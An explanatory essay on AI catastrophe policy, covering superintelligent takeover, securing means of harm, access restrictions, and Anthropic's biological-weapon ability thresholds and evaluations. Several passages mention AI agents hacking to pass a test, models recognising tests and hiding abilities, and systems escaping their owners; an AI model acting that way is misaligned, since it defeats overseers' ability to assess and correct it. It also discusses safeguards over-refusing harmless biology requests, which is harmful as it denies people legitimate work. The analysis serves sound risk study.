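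The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes raises the possibility that one superintelligence will end up in control of everything, in which case its goals would determine the future. Nielsen replies that aligning the superintelligence would still be only part of making it safe. Byrnes seems right about this case, since nobody else would have enough power to cause or prevent a catastrophe. The more likely such a takeover is, the more this weakens Nielsen's argument.

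Nielsen takes more seriously the objection that people usually deal with new dangers as they appear. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer, for example, after scientists found that it was thinning. He agrees that this works for most inventions but doubts that institutions could keep up with a superintelligence. Experts can also badly misjudge what they are building. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, a 1954 nuclear test whose designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15.

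### Choosing what to control

People who disagree about where the danger lies have reason to favour different policies.

| Policy | It makes most sense if | What it misses if that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Align a superintelligence, or don't build one | A superintelligence would gain power for itself and use it badly | People who misuse obedient systems or do great harm without one |
| Secure the means of harm | Most catastrophes require a few known means, such as germs or nuclear weapons | New means, and losses of human influence that involve no attack |
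| Limit who controls the system | Power stays with the people and institutions that own AI | Systems that escape their owners, if the owners can't control them |

Deciding not to build a superintelligence would remove the danger of a takeover by one and the danger that most concerns Nielsen. The danger from Sotos's biologists would remain, and people would have to do without any defences a superintelligence might have invented. Such a decision would also be difficult to organise. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as the company's first release since it called for "pacing the frontier". Anthropic released a more capable model, Fable 5.2, only seven weeks later.

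Securing the means of harm has the advantage of working against people as well as machines. Sotos points out that the United States has spent decades trying to make its nuclear weapons impossible to fire without authorization, with success so far. The systems that supply food, water and energy have no comparable protection, although many of them are connected to the internet. He compares them to the American telephone network, where nobody has stopped the 48 billion automated calls made each year. He wants a superintelligence with Stalin's intentions to have to operate in conditions more like Switzerland's than the Soviet Union's.

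This policy depends less than the others on forecasts about AI, so it makes sense even for people who think Sotos has underestimated superintelligence. But some means are too useful to lock up, such as the persuasion, money and ordinary computers that the AI begins with in Bostrom's scenario. Better security also wouldn't help against gradual disempowerment, in which people willingly hand over their influence, or against a prepotent AI that changed the Earth through ordinary industry.

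Limiting who controls AI can mean preventing any one company or government from controlling too much of it, or keeping dangerous abilities away from the public. Anthropic does the latter by offering one model in two forms. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions.

Such restrictions also stop legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. Checking users' identities doesn't completely solve the problem, because experts may also intend harm. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the company has blocked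 scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons.

Restricting access also gives a great deal of power to the company that decides who gets access. Nielsen proposes asking whether a piece of safety work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens the rest of society, and he nearly always prefers work that strengthens society. His question is even more important if power comes mainly from institutions, because the company that controls access might then be the greatest danger.

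### Testing for dangerous abilities

AI companies can judge many of these dangers without deciding whether a model is superintelligent. Their safety frameworks ask whether it has particular abilities that could lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- **CB-1:** the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage.
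- **CB-2:** the model could replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

A model could reach either threshold even if it wrote poor poetry and gave bad business advice. A model that reached CB-1 could increase the number of people able to cause a catastrophe, which is N in Sotos's calculation.

In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic found it only modestly different from Mythos 5.1, which had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and tended to make mistakes that only an expert would notice. Placing a model above CB-1 is partly a precaution, since Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether a model has crossed that threshold.

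Another of Anthropic's thresholds is based on a model's position as well as its abilities. It applies to models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can pursue goals while hiding what they are doing. The same model could therefore be above the threshold in one job and below it in another. This is a sensible way to judge danger if a mind's power depends on what it is connected to.

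Tests of knowledge and tests of practical help can give very different impressions of a model. On a virology test that included images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic also asked specialists to plan attacks with the model's help and rate its usefulness from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant the model saved them a significant amount of time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. No expert gave it a 4, the rating for a world-leading specialist. With so few judges, the result could depend a good deal on whom the company asked.

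In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with practical work in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that modelled the production of a virus. Half could use the internet and leading AI models from mid-2025, and the others could use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain the results.

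Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference too small to mean anything. The AI users did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55%, and generally got further through the steps of each task. But the models often gave them incorrect genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

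The trial is good evidence that an AI's high test scores don't guarantee it can turn beginners into capable laboratory workers, but it is weaker evidence that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If AI made each of Sotos's 3,000 biologists 1.4 times as likely to end civilisation, the median survival time would fall from 231 years to 165. Succeeding at a laboratory task is very different from ending civilisation, but the example shows that an effect too small for a trial to detect could still be important.

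The participants were also beginners working alone, so the trial can't show how much AI would help a skilled team. The models were more than a year old by November 2026, and a newer model that made fewer mistakes with genetic sequences might produce a very different result.

Ability can improve suddenly, too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned AI, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that knows it is being tested might behave better than usual or hide what it can do. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 hasn't reached CB-2, but doubts that such tests would give warning before a large jump.

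An ability test also can't show what a system will do with its ability. Before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, the research organisation METR (2026) spent ten working days testing whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research, but didn't try to assess its alignment. OpenAI's agents show why both ability and alignment tests are necessary. Knowing that they could hack would not have been enough to predict that they would do it to pass a test.

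A model's safeguards can change after its release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests with 542 biology prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Biologists probably welcomed that change, but a safeguard could weaken just as quickly without anyone outside the company noticing.

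Thresholds for particular abilities also cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of. A superintelligence might find a new way to cause harm that no existing test covers. Tests could also miss gradual disempowerment, because it might come from millions of useful answers, none of them dangerous by itself.
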